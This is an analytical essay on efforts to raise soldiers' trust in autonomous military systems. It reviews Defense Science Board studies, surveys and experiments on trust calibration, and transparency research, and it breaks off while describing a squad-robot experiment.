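# Whether psychologists and social scientists can change soldiers' mistrust of autonomous machines

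## What soldiers' mistrust means and why armed forces want to change it

In military use, an autonomous system is a machine that carries out all or part of a task without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a drone that flies itself back to base when it loses its radio link, software that sorts surveillance video, and a weapon that selects and attacks targets once someone has switched it on. Armed forces are buying more of these systems, but many of the people who have to work with them are reluctant to depend on them. Military psychologists in the United States have spent well over a decade studying that reluctance and ways to reduce it.

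The anthropologist Roberto González calls the psychologists and social scientists who try to change soldiers' mistrust "trust engineers". In *The Pentagon Wants Human Soldiers to Trust Their Robot Comrades* (2024), an IEEE Spectrum article adapted from his book *War Virtually* (2022), he wrote that nobody can know how far they will succeed. He also wondered whether trainers, who already prepare recruits to kill, might one day persuade them to trust robots without question. The mistrust may also be justified. If a machine does its job badly, a soldier who mistrusts it has judged it correctly, and a method that removed that mistrust would do harm.

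Soldiers do not dislike machines as such. *Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022), an excerpt from the book, describes American troops at Camp Taji in Iraq holding a funeral, with a bugler and a rifle salute, for Boomer, a 30-pound robot that had helped them find and disarm bombs. A Marine told González about a different robot, which accelerated and steered without any command and kept driving into ditches beside suspected explosives. That team eventually drove it over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose. These are only two anecdotes, and both robots were remote-controlled, so we can learn little from them about autonomy. Still, in each case the soldiers' feelings matched how well the robot worked.

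### Who wants soldiers to trust machines more

The case for changing soldiers' minds begins with the claim that the military underuses useful machines it already owns. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the US secretary of defense listed functions that engineers had proven but units seldom used fully: automated take-off and landing, navigation between set points, return to base after a loss of communications, and route planning. The task force concluded that one obstacle was a "lack of trust among operators" that a given system would work as intended.

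The task force attributed this mainly to how the systems had been designed and deployed, rather than to psychology. The Pentagon had rushed them into war zones without adequate support, training or worked-out procedures, and units often first learned to use them in combat. Poor design made the machines hard for operators to work with. Some systems were also "brittle", meaning that they performed well in the conditions their designers had foreseen and badly in others. Greater autonomy had created new ways to fail, including friendly-fire deaths like those the Patriot missile system caused in 2003. The misperceptions the task force complained of were those of the press and "some military leaders", who imagined computers taking uncontrolled action. On this account, operators had grounds for their doubts. Even so, the task force recommended training techniques that "explicitly build trust in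 autonomous systems", without making that trust depend on how well a given system performs.

González takes an example of what mistrust can accomplish from a 2015 article by Greg Smith, a US Navy commander. Drone operators sometimes lost contact with their aircraft and let them stray close to crewed ones. In 2010 a task force commander grounded his own crewed aircraft until he had assurances that the local control tower and the drone operators, who sat halfway around the world, would follow procedures more closely. A more trusting commander might have kept flying without demanding any change.

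From 2015 Pentagon officials promoted human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems work together on one mission. Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, said that year that it would be shameful if a robot were not the first through a breach within ten years. González suspects that officials took up the phrase "human-machine teaming" partly to blunt public criticism of "killer robots", since it spread soon after a well-publicised open letter against autonomous weapons. That may be true of the phrase, but the concern with operators' trust is older. The Board's task force raised it in 2012, the year before campaigners launched their coalition to ban such weapons.

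The Board returned to the subject in a second study and this time called trust "core" to wider adoption. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) set designers two requirements. A system has to behave reliably in the missions they built it for, and the people using it have to be able to tell, in the field, whether it is still operating within its "envelope of competence". Most of the barriers to trust that the Board identified were properties of machines:

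- operators cannot observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next, or step in when it goes wrong
- the crew and the computer pursue different goals, as in several airliner accidents of the 1990s, when pilots were trying to hold a landing approach while the flight computer was trying to abandon it
- interfaces are too slow for urgent decisions
- software that learns may change its behaviour after its testers have finished with it

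The Board suggested giving soldiers a record of a machine's training and competencies, much as they can learn about a human comrade from rank and service history. It spoke of an "appropriate calibration of trust", which implies that trust can be too high as well as too low. It also proposed ten demonstration projects, partly to build trust among troops.

González objects that the Board took the arrival of these systems for granted and never considered whether they were a good idea. The objection is largely fair, although the Board did acknowledge "potential perils". The under secretary who commissioned the study had asked what was hindering greater use of the systems, so the Board started from the assumption that greater use was desirable.

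Courtney Soboleski, a data scientist at the military contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, went further than the Board. In *The social science of soldier machine teaming* (2018), a commentary for the defence news site C4ISRNET, she argued that the obstacle to adding machines to military teams is "psychological", not a matter of doctrine or numbers. Her main evidence was a double standard in which a soldier counts as a useful marksman after hitting little more than half of the targets, but people would expect a machine never to miss. She also noted that Army doctrine calls for analysis of all available intelligence, yet senior officials had conceded that the Pentagon exploits at most 12 percent of what its surveillance collects. She proposed a "rewiring of military culture", in which AI trainers would work alongside experienced soldiers to develop "psychological feelings of safety", and the military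 would bring its standards for machines close to its standards for people.

Soldiers may well hold this double standard, but Soboleski cited no survey or experiment to show that they do. Her comparison is also incomplete, because a firing-range score measures whether a shooter hits a given target, while much of the worry about autonomous weapons is about whether the machine has picked the right target. A software fault also recurs in every copy of the software. Her own account contains a tension too, since she described soldiers coming to trust each other by watching one another perform when it mattered, over many missions. If trust between people grows out of performance, it differs from feelings of safety that trainers cultivate separately, even if the two look the same from outside.

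Both the Army and the Air Force have assigned psychologists to the problem. González reports that Jessie Chen, at the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory, has studied since 2003 how robots can fit into groups of people. Much of her work concerns transparency, which is how far a machine shows its user what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The Air Force Research Laboratory had a group for the subject, the Human Trust and Interaction Branch, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Researchers there compared people's personality profiles with their tendency to trust. They also showed volunteers a video of a guard robot using a Taser on someone, and found that women reported more trust in the robot than men did. In 2015 the Air Force invited proposals for bringing the "socio-emotional elements" of trust between people into teams of humans and robots.

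González also quotes the Air Force's chief scientist, who advised that better machine "etiquette", such as not interrupting a busy operator, can improve performance whether or not the system is reliable, and that people often trust machines more when they have humanlike features. A designer can therefore raise trust without making the machine work better. The chief scientist warned that humanlike features can also produce too much trust.

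This effort is smaller than it may seem. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched descriptions of US military research programmes and found the word "trust" in only 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI, or roughly 2 and 4 percent. A word count misses relevant work described in other terms, and CSET says the counts are low because defence researchers prefer to "build trust into the system" by making machines more transparent, explainable and reliable. The people working on trust may therefore typically be ordinary engineers. CSET regards this as a gap and wants more study of the people who use the machines, including how culture, stress and the habits of individual units affect their trust.

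Official interest has increased since. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026), an article from an Air Force public affairs office, quoted the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, on becoming an "AI-first warfighting force". Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?*, published by Defense One in September 2026, that the Air Force's future plans depend on whether airmen will trust AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

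Military and industry figures agree less on how to build trust. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a talk by Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, at an Air Force conference that same month. Hiatt said that when drones arrive in a mass and leave only seconds to respond, an airman has to trust the weapon enough to push the button, and that people should in time move outside the system's decision loop altogether. His company is in the counter-drone business, but the shortage of time he describes is real. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, emphasised experience. He thinks operators must "accumulate a basis for trust over time" with semiautonomous aircraft, in simulations and in the field (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, told a conference covered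 by MeriTalk that modern AI is becoming harder to explain, and that trust will have to come from leadership, culture and risk management as well as from technical transparency. Kendall's approach has a safeguard that the others lack, because experience with a bad machine lowers trust.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Officials who want more trust in AI may mean different things by "trust." A commentary in War on the Rocks warned that if Pentagon lawyers and compliance officers define the word, they will probably do so in terms of explainability and human supervision, and that the resulting investments would help more with assigning blame than with winning wars. Researchers also disagree about what it means. According to *Trust Us*, a paper on the field's two most cited definitions, one treats trust as an attitude and the other as an intention.

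Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, defined trust in *Trust in automation* (2004) as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The rival definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us* combines the two by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the risk they perceive, and that the result is the intention to be vulnerable. A soldier can think well of a bomb-disposal robot and be willing to depend on it in training, then refuse when a real bomb lies beside a school. In practical terms, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when being wrong would have bad consequences.

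Reliance is what the person then does, whether that is using the machine, following its advice or leaving it to act. Lee and See insist that reliance is distinct from trust. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. In the military, a commander can also order a soldier to rely on a machine the soldier does not trust.

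Two kinds of failure can follow, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work. Misuse is relying on automation when its performance does not justify it, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system for a day or more and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Both terms describe behaviour, and the corresponding attitudes are overtrust and undertrust. Overtrust is trusting a machine more than its performance in the situation warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trusting it less than that. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability.

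To show that soldiers undertrust their machines, researchers need to compare how much the soldiers trust them with how well the machines perform in the conditions those soldiers face.

### What a questionnaire can measure

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. On a widely used scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, respondents rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it, and seven are favourable, such as that the system is dependable. Researchers commonly reverse the ratings on the five distrust items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve. Someone who marks 2 on every distrust item and 5 on every favourable one scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4.

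A score of 5.4 is useful for comparing groups, or the same people before and after a course. But it contains no information about the machine, so a researcher cannot use it to judge whether the respondent trusts the machine too much or too little. It is also a single number for a system that may be excellent at one task and poor at another. One of the favourable statements is that the respondent is familiar with the system, and a soldier who has spent months with a bad machine could truthfully rate that statement highly.

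The score also doesn't measure behaviour. For the reasons Lee and See give, a person may report high trust and leave the machine switched off, or report low trust and follow its advice because there is no time to check it. To measure reliance, researchers have to watch how often people accept a recommendation, hand over control or override the system. The setting also matters, because willingness to depend on a machine, unlike a favourable attitude towards it, involves accepting risk, and a volunteer who accepts a computer's advice in a laboratory risks very little.

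### Why more trust can make results worse

Suppose that a soldier has to identify 200 targets, 100 by day and 100 by night. Working alone, the soldier gets 80 right in each set. A machine gets 95 right by day and 60 by night. The results depend on when the soldier relies on it:

| When the soldier relies on the machine | Correct by day | Correct by night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 80 | 160 |
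| Always | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| By day only | 95 | 80 | 175 |
| By night only | 80 | 60 | 140 |

Moving this soldier from no trust to full trust results in five fewer correct identifications. A soldier who never uses the machine undertrusts it by day, and so makes 15 fewer correct identifications, but is right not to use it at night. A soldier who always uses it gains those 15 by day but loses 20 at night. Both lack what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A soldier with poor resolution trusts the machine about as much when it is right 95 percent of the time as when it is right 60 percent of the time.

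The same holds for partial trust. If the soldier relies on the machine for a share *d* of the daytime targets and a share *n* of the night-time targets, chosen at random, the expected total is 160 + 15*d* − 20*n*. A course that raises reliance from one target in five to three in five, both day and night, lowers the expected total from 159 to 157. The soldier's questionnaire score would very likely go up, which would make the course look successful.

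Always relying on the machine gives more correct answers than never relying on it whenever more than four-sevenths of the targets, about 57 percent, appear in daylight. If 160 of the 200 targets came by day, always relying on it would give 176 correct answers and never relying on it 160, though relying on it only by day would still do best, with 184. Trials held mostly in good conditions can therefore make a general increase in trust look beneficial, and the troops may then carry that trust into worse conditions.

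The machine correctly identifies 77.5 percent of the original 200 targets, and the soldier 80 percent. An army that compared only those averages would not use the machine and would give up 15 correct identifications. This gives some support to the argument in *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) that armed forces should look beyond the reliability of an AI model to its "cognitive fit" with the people around it.

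The arithmetic treats all mistakes as equal, which no army would. If the machine's errors at night included firing on friendly troops, the 20 identifications lost after dark would matter far more than the 15 gained by day. The soldier would also need to know the machine's record by day and at night, and with a new system perhaps nobody does.

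## Surveys of cadets, soldiers and officers

Researchers have surveyed military personnel in Australia, the United States, Finland and Estonia about autonomous systems. Few respondents rejected the machines outright. Most would work beside a machine that a person controls, but many became reluctant once it could decide for itself to use force. Those who gave reasons mostly doubted the machines' safety and accuracy.

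### Willingness falls as machines control more force

In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) reported on an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all of them aged 18 to 24. The cadets said how willing they were to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", given descriptions of four robots. When a human operator controlled every function, 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. This rose to 6 percent when the robot was under human control but could perform some preprogrammed functions alone. The third robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within predefined areas. A little under a third of the cadets were unwilling to deploy with it, and 51.7 percent were willing. The fourth could apply force independently, which would make it a lethal autonomous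 weapon under most definitions.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy with the fourth robot, but their breakdown by service gives an average of about 47 percent, weighted by the size of each service. The share was 50 percent among Air Force cadets, 48.2 percent among Army cadets and 41.9 percent among Navy midshipmen. Galliott and Wyatt may have included cadets who were unsure, as they do elsewhere in the article when counting those who felt discomfort. Even at 47 percent, cadets were about fourteen times as likely to be unwilling to deploy with the fourth robot as with the one under full human control.

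The wording of the questions also mattered. Fifty-one cadets were unwilling or unsure when asked about the robot fully controlled by a person, although Galliott and Wyatt point out that the description would fit equipment the Australian forces already use, such as remotely operated gun turrets on armoured vehicles. Some people seem to react to the word "robot". In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found a larger wording effect among American civilians. Opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 percent when the question stated that the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

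American soldiers were divided too. Between December 2023 and September 2024, the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, surveyed over 130 soldiers, some after field exercises and others online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes four questionnaires. The largest, with 140 respondents, concerned battlefield robots in general, and 88 people wrote free-text answers about fully autonomous lethal weapons. Some wrote that they would never use one. Others would accept one if a person supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and a few positions allowed the AI to identify, target and attack without help. Respondents were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and watches targets. The paper gives no percentages for these positions, so we don't know how many soldiers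 held each view.

European officers set much the same limit. Pekarev (2023), in *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)*, interviewed 18 military personnel for an Estonian research project on ground robots. They agreed that AI should at most be a tool for making decisions, and that no machine should have discretion to use lethal force. They also found it inconceivable that an AI could have a patriot's will to fight for freedom. Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but better engineering would not remove at least one of the objections.

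*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, reports a survey of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. The students were officers with ten to fifteen years of service, and 134 replied, or 69 percent of those invited. One survey statement was that advanced AI could run precisely defined and limited operations, "including giving orders to soldiers". The officers were to assume that the law allowed this and that other NATO members had approved something similar. Even so, many answered that a human must keep responsibility for lethal force. Some thought an AI could give an order when there was practically no alternative to the action, or that it could give orders to machines but not to people. Few wanted to confine AI to minor work, and several said that limiting it to routine data collection would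 deliberately weaken their own forces.

### The reasons are mostly about performance

Cadets in the Australian survey rated how important each of thirteen possible risks was to their views. Over 86 percent rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as important, 83 percent safety, 75.5 percent loss of human control and 59.4 percent accountability. Fewer than half rated effects on unit cohesion as important. Between 83 and 89 percent rated a possible reduction in harm to Australian forces, allies or civilians as an important benefit, but only 26.5 percent said the same of lower costs, which defence planners often cite.

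Galliott and Wyatt recommend adding trust-building and acclimatisation exercises to the academy's curriculum. These exercises could correct cadets' mistaken beliefs about a particular machine and teach them when it fails. They would not improve the machine's accuracy, which the cadets cared about most.

The soldiers in the Armaments Center survey worried about malfunctions, bad weather, battery life, lost network connections and situations the designers had not foreseen. They judged the weapon as a whole, including its weight and ruggedness, rather than the AI by itself. They expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal and reduce their workload, but they did not regard the machines as teammates or "battle buddies", even though the Pentagon talks of human-machine teaming. Some indicated that they would need to stay near an AI system and watch it more closely to be sure it was working,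 which would use up part of the labour the machine was supposed to save.

In free-text answers, soldiers wanted a weapon to tell friend from foe at least 90 percent of the time, and some demanded 100 percent accuracy in recognising friendly forces and civilians. This resembles Soboleski's double standard for people and machines, but Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report what accuracy the same soldiers expected of human comrades, so the answers cannot confirm it. Only 22 people completed a separate questionnaire on how confident an AI would have to be in its own output before a soldier acted on it. Their average answer was 70 to 80 percent.

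Soldiers also named the evidence that would change their minds: a system's success and failure rates in similar missions, test results from disinterested third parties and, above all, direct experience with it in adverse conditions. Similarly, many of the Finnish officers wanted thorough testing, reliability proven in practice and workings they could understand before they would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield. People need this kind of information to judge how far to trust a system.

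### Ground controllers and drones

A dispute over drones shows how hard it is to tell whether soldiers' doubts are justified. In 2014 and early 2015 the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 American troops who call in or help direct air strikes whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. They reported in Foreign Affairs that 63 percent preferred crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the troops on the ground were at high risk. Almost 90 percent did when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack plane than ten drones.

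Human pilots at distant bases flew the drones, so respondents were judging people as well as machines. Some pictured the pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional connection to the troops below. Because the survey was about remotely controlled drones, it is only indirect evidence about attitudes to autonomous machines.

Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. They also examined whether experience raises trust. Troops who had controlled armed drones in combat were no more likely to prefer them. Those who had worked with drones more than average were slightly more likely to prefer them, but chance would produce a gap that large about 31 percent of the time if experience made no difference. The share preferring drones was twice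 as high among troops who had more contact than average with drone crews. Chance would produce that result about 11 percent of the time, which is suggestive but short of the usual 5 percent standard.

Macdonald and Schneider stressed that they had not tried to establish whether the troops' perceptions were accurate, but their critics argued about that question. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018), the latter of whom had directed strikes in Iraq, attributed the mistrust to unfamiliarity. They knew of one documented case in which a drone had hit US troops in Iraq or Afghanistan, against dozens involving crewed aircraft, although they acknowledged that there were more crewed aircraft. A reply from the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) took the troops' doubts more seriously. According to the reply, drone pilots saw sharp video of a small area but had little sense of what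 surrounded it. This "soda straw" view could lead to mistakes when they supported troops in a confused fight, so the remedy was to improve the drones.

*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), by nine military authors, several of them senior drone pilots, then compared the stated preferences with combat records. It reported that over 70 percent of Reaper drone strikes in the battle for Sirte, Libya, were "danger-close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk of injury. Some landed within 25 metres of them. Almost 90 percent of the survey's respondents had preferred a crewed aircraft in this situation. Anderson and colleagues also criticised the survey's sample. Respondents had referred the researchers to other respondents, which tends to gather people who know one another and think alike. Some were fires observers, who are not certified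 to control an air attack, and about half of Marine controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft.

The criticisms of the sample are sound, but the strike records do not establish what the troops preferred, because controllers can only use the aircraft that commanders make available. The Reaper also carried a small missile suited to fighting in cities, where a fighter's bombs could have killed the troops they were meant to help. Much of this fighting took place after the survey ended, and several of the critics flew drones for a living. They also gave a good reason to think the earlier doubts were fair. By their figures, the Air Force's Predator drones had received less than 4 percent as much training time per flight hour as its fighters since September 2001. Troops may have been right both to mistrust the drones and crews they knew in 2014 and to rely on better ones later.

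### What a conjoint experiment adds

Macdonald and Schneider's respondents chose between two broad kinds of aircraft, which differed in sensors, weapons and crew training as well as in where the pilot sat. A conjoint experiment separates the effects of such features. Researchers list a machine's features, such as accuracy and degree of autonomy, and write several versions of each. A computer combines these versions at random into invented machines, and each respondent judges several of them.

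Because the features vary independently, the highly accurate machines have, on average, the same mix of other features as the less accurate ones. The effect of accuracy is then a simple subtraction:

effect = average rating with high accuracy − average rating with low accuracy

Researchers call this the average marginal component effect. It is an average over every combination the computer can produce, including strange ones such as a communications relay that kills civilians.

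Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran such an experiment in October 2023 with officers at that college and the Naval War College. The services draw their generals and admirals from the students of these colleges. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. Each rated their trust in nine invented AI systems from 1 to 5, giving over 800 ratings in total. The systems varied in nine features: platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Systems with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59, a difference of 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale.

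| Change in the invented system | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
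| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, more than three times that of full autonomy. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the system was used for strikes. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China, Russia or an American ally also had it. One officer wrote that civilian casualties would be acceptable if a system saved "at least as many US soldiers".

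Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical of AI, but most of his figures suggest mild trust. The only average he reports below the middle of the scale is 0.47, for systems that killed the most civilians. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, which reflects reservations about autonomy but not rejection of it.

There is also some doubt about whether the officers were judging battlefield machines or AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. In *Trust but verify*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko (2024) presented the results as evidence about AI on the battlefield. The version published in January 2026 presents them as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those leaders make during a crisis. The two appear to report the same survey, since the month, the colleges, the nine features and several of the officers' remarks match. The officers were asked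 to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" against a peer adversary. That describes equipment for fighting and does not mention advice to presidents or generals. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and he invites researchers who disagree to test explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, it is safer to treat this as a study of battlefield machines.

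In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko denies that this was misplaced optimism. The students' willingness to use inaccurate systems could still be a bad sign, since an inaccurate weapon may hit the wrong people. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warned against deferring to young people because they grew up with computers. He said that people who are used to a technology may be less critical of it than they should be.

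### Approving systems they do not trust

Lushenko ran another, simpler experiment at the two war colleges in the same month. He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Each of four groups read about AI that made either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic ones, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth group, a baseline, read a scenario without these details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

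In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) found that officers had the least trust in AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 percent below the baseline. When humans oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 percent below the baseline. Both the level of decision and the type of oversight affected trust in this experiment, which is a reason for caution about his later argument that attitudes carry over between levels.

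Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight, in which machines in effect direct soldiers in combat, more than the other three arrangements. Their support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it. Lushenko calls this gap a serious problem and suggests that officers feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare they have doubts about. In the podcast he put it more strongly, saying that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders describe AI as game-changing.

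That may be so, but a gap between ratings of trust and support is not evidence of pressure, because the two ratings measure different things. An officer can want the Army to adopt a weapon because an enemy will have it, or because it shortens the time between finding a target and firing, and still doubt that it will perform as expected. Some Finnish officers reasoned this way in the autumn of 2025, arguing that limits on AI would only hand the advantage to the adversary. That is a reason to acquire AI, but it doesn't show that AI works. Most answers that autumn favoured using AI as widely as possible, a marked change from earlier responses, though the change may partly reflect a different class of students.

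Officers who approve a system they mistrust may insist on more testing and monitor it closely. But they may also send it to units and order soldiers to rely on it, and their private doubts would then make no one safer.

### Stated trust and actual use

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared what cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, said about AI with what they did. In May 2025 the researchers gave 236 cadets a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

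The two groups expressed almost the same trust in AI, scoring 0.61 and 0.59 on an index from 0 to 1, but they behaved differently when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds. The researchers' statistical model put the chance of following that advice at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The researchers class this error as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A person's stated trust in AI did not significantly predict whether they would make this error. Horowitz and Kahn had found a loose connection between trust and behavior in their larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, from which the civilians came. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they reported that people's readiness to switch to an AI's answer did not rise in a straight line with their trust.

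The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6 percent). The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians lived in several countries, took the test three years earlier and got 52 percent of the practice questions right, against the cadets' 77 percent. The model adjusts for the practice scores but not for country or year.

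They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, which would point to widespread undertrust if the figure were reliable. They say that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, only about 524 trials should have included AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the cadet in about half of those. The analysis contains 516 trials. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to count cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice.

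Most of the other surveys recorded no behaviour and were about machines that do not exist. An imaginary robot has no performance record, so the answers cannot show whether respondents trust it too little. Mezzacappa and colleagues criticised their own questionnaires on similar grounds. They want future surveys to distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons and to question soldiers about specific systems they have used. A survey of 142 F-16 pilots came closer to this, because it was about a safety system already in service on their aircraft.

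The samples have limits too. Galliott and Wyatt's respondents and the West Point cadets were students who had yet to command troops. Lushenko calls his war college officers a convenience sample, meaning he surveyed people he could reach rather than a cross-section of the services. At West Point, fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit. People who volunteer for a study of AI may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

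These studies also provide little evidence about armed forces outside the West. Researchers have surveyed Korean soldiers, but Lushenko notes that this work described attitudes without testing what causes them. In China and Russia, the nine-country survey covered only urban civilians. American and Finnish officers often cite Chinese and Russian adoption of AI as a reason to adopt more themselves, but what those countries build and buy does not show whether their soldiers trust it.

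## Experiments that change what the machine tells people or how it behaves

In a laboratory, researchers can simulate a machine and decide in advance how often it will be right. They can then compare people's trust with the machine's actual record, which surveys about imaginary machines did not allow.

Researchers usually change one feature of the machine, such as how much its display explains, and keep everything else the same. Some randomly assign each participant to one version, while others have every participant work with every version, in an order that varies from person to person. A full experiment measures trust, reliance and task performance separately. Many experiments omit one, often performance. Without a measure of performance, researchers cannot tell whether higher trust led to better decisions.

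### Jessie Chen's model of transparency

Much of the American military research on this subject builds on a model from Jessie Chen's group at the Army Research Laboratory. Operators sometimes doubted an automated system because they could not tell what it was doing or why. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed sorting the information on a machine's display into three levels:

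- Level 1 is what the machine is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is why, including its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including the likely outcome, the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

The levels come from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. In her account, people perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, then predict what will happen next.

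If a robot travelling with a squad turned off the planned path, a level 1 display would show the new route. Level 2 would add that mortar fire had recently hit the old route. Level 3 would add that the robot should arrive with half its battery left, though the state of the ground ahead is uncertain. A soldier who sees only the new route has to guess whether the robot is avoiding danger or malfunctioning.

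A display does not always need all three levels. Someone with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and her co-authors also expected more information to mean more work for the operator, who has to read it.

They wrote that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If a display reveals that a robot is unreliable, people should trust it less. A good display would lead people to accept more of the machine's correct suggestions and overrule more of its wrong ones.

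Their recommendation that military displays give the chance of mission success rather than the chance of failure fits this aim less well. They cited research in which people took more risks when the same choice was worded as a loss. But an 80 percent chance of success is the same as a 20 percent chance of failure, so the wording can change a soldier's decision without telling the soldier anything more about the machine.

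### The Autonomous Squad Member

The laboratory tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that would accompany an infantry squad. For *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) paid 45 American college students $15 an hour to work with a simulated version. The students watched an icon of the robot move along a route and answered questions about it, such as which of its resources had just fallen. They were split into three groups of 15. The first group saw only the state of the robot's battery, mechanical parts, communications and sensors. The second also saw coloured zones that marked hazards and advantages, such as enemy shelling or smooth ground. The third saw all of this plus the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route and the uncertainty about the zones.

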